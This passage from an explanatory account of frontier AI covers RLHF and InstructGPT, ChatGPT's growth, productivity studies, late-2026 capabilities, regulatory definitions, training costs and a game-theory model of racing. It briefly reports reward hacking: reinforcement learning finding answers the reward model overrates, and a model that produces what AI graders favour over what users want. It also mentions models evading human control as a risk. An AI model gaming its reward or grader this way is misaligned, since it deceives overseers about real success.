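OpenAI first used the method on language in 2019 and 2020, to write in a particular style and to summarize text. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to almost anything a customer might ask. They started from three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out early versions. The procedure is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

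Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This already made the model much more useful. But writing answers is slow, and imitation cannot teach a model that one acceptable answer is better than another.

For the second step, the models produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking is efficient, since an ordered list of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and gives a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Its loss is:

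loss = average of −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here *y_w* is the answer that the contractor preferred and *y_l* is the other one. This is the formula for robot clips written differently, because σ turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice. Suppose the reward model gives two answers 2 points and 1 point. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the contractor preferred the second. The formula averages the loss over all the pairs from one prompt together. When the team shuffled the pairs and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted.

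The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, with no people involved. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward had a second term:

reward = r(x, y) − β × ln(p_new(y | x) ÷ p_demo(y | x))

Here, *p_new* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to its answer, *p_demo* is the probability that the model from the first step assigns to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the model loses 2.3β points for giving it.

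The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments. It was trained on answers written by ordinary versions of the language model, so its scores are less reliable for text unlike those answers. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning could find strange answers that score highly but that no person would want. The robot hand had the same problem, except that the imperfect measure there was the camera's view.

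Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced most of this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step. For the largest model, the whole procedure took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given the winning text from the contest.

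This means that most people find a weaker model's answer more useful than a stronger model's non-answer, not that the small model knew more than the large one. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions improved.

The comparison might have been unfair because most of the judges were people whose preferences had shaped the model, and because the prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT. The team checked for both problems. Contractors who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, and the results changed little with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

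On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of cases compared with 41%. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise.

The reward model also had no single clear standard of a good answer to learn, since two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. The model predicted their choices correctly about as often, so it may have been close to the limit of what it could learn from their rankings.

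Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of benchmark tasks with written instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of these models nearly four times out of five. Benchmarks mostly consisted of tasks that a computer could easily grade, such as classification and short factual questions. These made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

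### ChatGPT and its users

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview." OpenAI built it on a successor to GPT-3 and trained it much like InstructGPT, but on conversations. Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, so the model learned to handle follow-up questions and corrections.

OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT. Some employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic. It had a million in five days. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but nothing like this popularity. He also said that its scores on standard benchmarks were not very different from those of earlier models. OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months, mainly to programmers, but from November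 anyone could type a question into a web page for free and usually get an answer.

| Date | Users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million in total | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month | UBS, a bank, from web traffic |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 400 million a week | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week | OpenAI |
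| February 2026 | more than 900 million a week | OpenAI |

The best-known of these figures, 100 million people in two months, is the weakest. UBS estimated it from visits to the website, and a monthly count includes people who looked once and never returned. The later figures are the company's own, but they count weekly users, which is a stricter measure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and other economists, some of them at OpenAI, gives the most detailed account. It reports that in July 2025, 700 million people, about a tenth of the world's adults, used ChatGPT each week and sent 18 billion messages, or about 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work.

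### When AI began to be worth using

Spam filters and web search were valuable long before general-purpose language models. The popularity of these models is some evidence that they are valuable too, but people also spend hours on things that do them little good. Studies that compare work done with and without AI are better evidence, and the earliest good one is of a tool that people were using well before ChatGPT.

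Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company, most of them in the Philippines. From late 2020, the company gradually gave them an assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, that watched their chats with customers and suggested replies. The economists compared agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it, though access was mostly not assigned at random. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled gained roughly a third, while the best gained little in speed and lost slightly in quality. An agent with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as one with more than six months' experience and no tool.

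In early 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an experiment in which they paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to write typical work documents such as press releases and short reports. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second of two tasks. Those with access took 40% less time, and experienced people in the same occupations, who did not know which texts involved AI, rated the quality of their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most here too. But each task took only about half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular company or its customers, and chatbots do best on tasks like these.

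In one trial with expert programmers, by contrast, AI slowed the work down. In early 2025, the research nonprofit METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and rejecting the rest took time.

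METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table converts changes in time into tasks completed per hour so that all these results are on one scale.

| Study | People | Measured effect of AI | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | +15% |
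| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | 40% less time | +67% |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 developers | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, late 2025, new | 47 developers | 4% less time | +4% |

Neither of the last two results rules out zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and probably underestimated the benefit.

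METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem because nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot on a single task and can't show how either group would have done without AI, but it suggests that better models are still making a large difference to skilled people.

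Language models were therefore worth money to at least one employer by early 2021, and to many office workers by early 2023. Experts working on their own code seem to have benefited later, perhaps during 2025. The early studies suggest that a model helps most when it supplies knowledge the person lacks. This was often true for the support agents and writers, but the programmers in METR's first trial had spent years on projects of a million lines or more, so the model had less to add.

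### What models can do in late 2026

The most impressive results are in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Kelly and colleagues contrast such achievements with the same generation of models' failures on easy questions. Their benchmark has 544 easy questions. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answers each question repeatedly.

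The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but 85.8% on average when they had to succeed on all four. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

The exam's results overstate how often models fail at easy things, because its designers kept only the types of question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. The pattern of errors is more informative. Visual perception, the field where AlexNet made deep learning famous, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text.

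Everyday errands, which Apple promised to take over with Siri in 2011, are also still hard to delegate. ShellBench, a test built from records of real use, has AI agents work with simulated emails, calendars, receipts and chats. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* relays a TechCrunch report that the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three attempts at the same task on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school almost 80% of the time. OpenAI had introduced the same model with a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer. The two tests have different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the OSWorld score would expect a more dependable assistant.

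#### Paid work

Epoch AI has tried to measure value more directly by giving models its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would a colleague's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82%. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

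A model can meet 82% of the criteria and still finish nothing to the required standard, because one error can make the whole result wrong. Someone has to find and fix the remaining 18%, and that may take an expert. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, counts only the projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The share is growing quickly, but it is still far from the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

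Of all kinds of paid work, models have advanced furthest in software. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an Anthropic engineer, as an experiment, asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. No model from 2023 could have built anything close to it, though this was the developer's own demonstration and a prototype is easier to build than a product that people depend on.

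Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 on tasks from programming a keyboard to starting a business. He judges it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), defining AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most whole jobs.

Much of this unevenness may arise because programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward. For most other work, the reward still has to come from a person's judgment or from a model that imitates it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If he is right,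 training can still reward a model for appearing to succeed, the problem Christiano and colleagues ran into with a robot hand.

An unreliable system can be very valuable to people who can check its work, as AI research shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Such answers deserve some doubt, because METR's programmers misjudged how much AI was helping them in 2025. The researchers' actual use is stronger evidence. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, although the researchers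 were not spending their own money.

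## What a frontier model is and why few developers build one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are frontier models. The term became common in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The term covers any model, such as BERT or GPT-3, that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model supports many products but is unfinished on its own. A defect in the model can therefore appear in every product built on it.

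Whether a model is a frontier model depends on how it compares with others, so BERT stopped being one years ago, when newer models overtook it. It will always be a foundation model, because that term depends on a model's training and range of uses.

### GPT-4 and the end of open publishing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Its technical report used mostly exams designed for people to compare it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The percentiles below show the share of human test takers each model matched or outscored.

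| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| LSAT, for law school applicants | about 40th percentile | about 88th percentile |
| SAT mathematics | about 70th percentile | about 89th percentile |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 10th–19th percentile | 6th–12th percentile |
| Codeforces programming contests | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
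| MMLU benchmark | 70.0% right | 86.4% right |

GPT-4 did well on exams that reward wide reading and badly on contests that require original problem-solving.

The widely reported bar exam result overstates GPT-4's performance. It compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, when many candidates are retaking it after failing. In 2024, the MIT researcher Eric Martínez recalculated the result and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of people who took the exam in July, and at about the 48th percentile of those who passed.

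OpenAI did not disclose how much computing it used to train GPT-4, but the think tank IFP estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times as much as for GPT-3. An iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do that many calculations. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips and energy for the training run cost about $40 million, counting only the part of the chips' useful life that the run used up. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which may also include staff and earlier experiments.

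OpenAI's report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more than safety at that point, and that OpenAI had been wrong to be so open earlier. He had already expected in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, so this was less of a reversal than it sounded.

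Withholding details about GPT-4 was still a sharp break with the field's habits. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and his co-authors named the model of graphics card they used. Google published the transformer design in 2017, which let OpenAI build GPT-1 on it within a year. Even the GPT-3 paper listed the number of parameters, the sources of the training text and the compute. But two months after GPT-4's release, Google also withheld the size of its new language model, PaLM 2.

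Since then, much of the open publishing has come from companies trying to catch up, including Meta and several Chinese developers. They release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and often describe their methods in detail, but they disclose less about their data. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in 2026. None came with the training data information that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

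### Where to draw the line

Governments that want rules for the most advanced models need a definition that developers can apply. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the group defined frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceed "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models." This definition fits a model in development well. Taken literally, though, it excludes the same model after release, because that model is then one of the existing models. It also excludes any new model that is slightly less capable than the best existing one.

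*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones like a program that designs toxic molecules, because more specific laws can deal with those.

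A definition based on danger suits regulation, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. There is no reliable way to do this before training. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities instead.

Training compute is much easier to use. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and it correlates with a model's abilities and with how much the developer can spend on compliance. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold. They said its main weakness is that algorithms improve every year, so the same compute produces a more capable model, and suggested that the threshold could fall over time to compensate. Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds but set them at fixed numbers.

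| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers can contest the presumption | These duties began in August 2025 |
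| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the California total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording and also mentions reinforcement learning. Counting later training closes a loophole that Anderljung and colleagues foresaw, in which one company releases a model just below the threshold and another trains it further.

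#### A hard case

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how these definitions can disagree. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule for training compute gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American ones. Yet the model scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

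DeepSeek-V3 does not meet any compute threshold in the table. It also falls outside the Forum's definition, because it came close to the best models without exceeding them. It might qualify under the definition based on danger, but only after testing and debate over how dangerous a model must be. GPT-4 made the term popular, but at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would not be a frontier model under either state's law.

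New York's original act came closer to covering cheap imitators. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it also applied to models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The act covered other models only if their computing cost exceeded $100 million. The amendment removed both provisions.

The revenue test creates another gap. Epoch AI lists revenue of $53 million for the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and $27 million for its competitor Z.ai in the first half of that year. With revenue that low, either company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and avoid most of the two states' requirements.

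The European approach handles these cases best, at least in principle. With a compute threshold, most developers can tell in advance whether their model counts. The Commission can also add a model that turns out to be more capable than its compute suggests, but only after someone notices the discrepancy.

### Why few can follow

#### Training compute and its cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two dated examples give a rough check. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ and is the largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings. The dates are 5.1 years apart:

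5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10²³) ≈ 1,590

1,590^(1 ÷ 5.1) ≈ 4.2

Compute therefore grew about 4.2-fold a year between these two models, within Epoch AI's range of four to six and close to the doubling every six months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010. Because growth compounds, a fivefold yearly increase would have multiplied compute by about 3,700 over the same period, instead of 1,590.

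Training costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that costs grow 3.5-fold a year while compute grows 5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. That is close to the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar that it found separately for AI chips. Cottier and colleagues had found that costs grew more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a run like GPT-4's cost $40 million, a frontier run three years later would cost about $550 million at their rate and $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's.

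These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments. A developer that could pay for the final run but not for the failed attempts before it would probably not reach the frontier.

#### Chips and data centers

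Krizhevsky's graphics cards sold for about $500 each. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives launch prices of $5,700 for Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2016 and $34,000 for its successor in 2022, the H100. The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar, so training a model of a given size has become much cheaper. But keeping up with the largest models has become expensive, because developers have spent the savings, and far more money, on training bigger ones.

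The supply of chips is also limited. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and three companies make most of the special memory they need. Even a new competitor with enough money may have to wait for its hardware.

The chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. Building one takes about two years. When Epoch AI spreads the initial cost over the equipment's expected life and adds running costs, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computers last only three years. Most developers rent their computing, so they avoid the initial payment but still pay for what they use.

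#### Staff

Anthropic projected that in 2025 it would spend $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Staff would therefore make up at most 30% of the total. The share was 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

Developers spend less on pay than on computing, but the most experienced researchers are as hard to get as the chips. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. That would be nearly seven times what Google had paid per person for Geoffrey Hinton's company. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large.

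### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

The best evidence against high barriers to entry came from DeepSeek. The company reported that training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026).

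DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was probably accurate, but many people misunderstood it. DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It was also based on a rental price, but the 2,048 chips used in the training run would have cost about $70 million to buy at the launch price of the H100, the chip they were adapted from for the Chinese market.

V3's efficiency also mostly followed an existing trend. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, so at that rate, matching it in December 2024 should have taken about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what DeepSeek used. V3 was somewhat better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but not by enough to justify a panic about Nvidia.

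Open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks. R1 was 130 days behind on its release, because that many days had passed since OpenAI released o1-preview. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

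Most other measurements show a larger gap:

| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, by the length of tasks that models can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions that anyone can read, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how the models perform on new work. All these figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

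Open-weight models don't show that building a frontier model has become cheap, either. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to this size and some to distillation from Anthropic's Claude. His median guess was that it was six months behind the frontier. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but the files take up about 1.5 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

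Catching up to the frontier costs less than advancing it because followers know what is possible, can use better algorithms and can learn from the leader's outputs. Spending at the frontier therefore seems to buy a lead of three to ten months. Customers have been willing to pay for that lead. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

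### The frontier in December 2026

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, also have enough computing to compete. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity each of the five had at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of H100 chips:

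| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Computing power alone does not determine who leads, since Anthropic had about a third less than OpenAI. But each of the five had the equivalent of at least half a million H100s, while the DeepSeek run that frightened investors used about two thousand similar chips.

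These companies also depend on one another. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $110 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI for computing, though either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings give the clearest evidence of how much it costs to compete at the frontier. It had already raised $141.1 billion privately, about a thousand times what OpenAI's nonprofit received in donations. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

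Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares at the same price added $26 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) notes that the founders sold more than 23 million of the shares, so about $2 billion went to them rather than to the company. If Anthropic's spending on computing keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has since 2023, the money the company received would pay for about 13 months of computing.

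Anthropic needed capital mainly because it has promised to spend more than $475 billion on computing over the next seven to ten years, most of it regardless of how much it uses. It did not need the money to survive, since it had $112.4 billion in cash in June and its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. The promised spending averages $48 billion to $68 billion a year, which that revenue could cover if Anthropic had few other costs and kept its customers. A new developer would have to make similar promises before it had any customers.

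## What counts as a race, and when this one began

By late 2026, journalists, politicians and the companies themselves routinely described the competition among frontier developers as a race. The word implies more than competition. Two bakeries on one street can compete for decades without either of them winning, and neither has to hurry. A competition is a race when it meets three conditions:

1. The rivals seek the same end.
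2. They believe that coming first matters.
3. They change their conduct because of one another.

Two laboratories that both want AGI are not racing if each would be content to let the other build it. OpenAI described this situation in its charter, where it promised to help a careful rival that was close to building AGI. The hardest condition to establish is usually that a rival changed a company's conduct, because this requires guessing what the company would have done without the rival.

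### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Two years before OpenAI existed, three researchers at Oxford worked out what a race might do to safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, make these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
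- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 for a team that does not care who wins, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

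Suppose that Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. B will do so because A's victory is worth nothing to it, while winning gives it a nearly 70% chance of success. A therefore has to cut its safety too, to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. B could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. A wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

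With less enmity, B has less reason to gamble. If A wins with safety *s*, B's expected value is *s* × (1 − *e*). To overtake A, B has to accept a safety level just below *s* minus A's lead. The two choices are equally good for B when:

safety of the leading team = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

At an enmity of 0.5, A can maintain a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the chance is 90%.

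Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
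| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity and, in this table, with the number of teams. But when skill matters much more and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled on fewer precautions. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because they have to choose precautions for an average situation. With more information, a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

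#### Which assumptions fit real laboratories

The assumption that precautions take time is realistic for work such as testing a finished model, which delays its release. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as a leader of OpenAI's safety research, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported his complaint along with other departures. But some safety work improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from safety research, and ChatGPT would have been much less useful without it.

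The assumption of a single, decisive victory fits the record badly. Developers have released dozens of models, correcting faults between releases, and competitors have usually caught up with the leader within months. The assumption would become more realistic if one company's AI began to improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up, as Elon Musk feared in 2015.

What laboratories know about one another falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table. They can all see benchmark scores for public models, but each has unreleased models that its rivals can only guess at.

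The teams in the model also have equal stakes, unlike real companies. A small start-up and a company with billions of users may judge the same embarrassing mistake very differently. So the percentages don't measure the real odds of a disaster. The more useful result is that a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and Google's behavior around the release of ChatGPT is a reasonable test of that.

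### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 and described a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. Its successor, LaMDA, followed in 2021. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas wanted Google to release their chatbot to the public. When Google would not, they left to found Character.AI.

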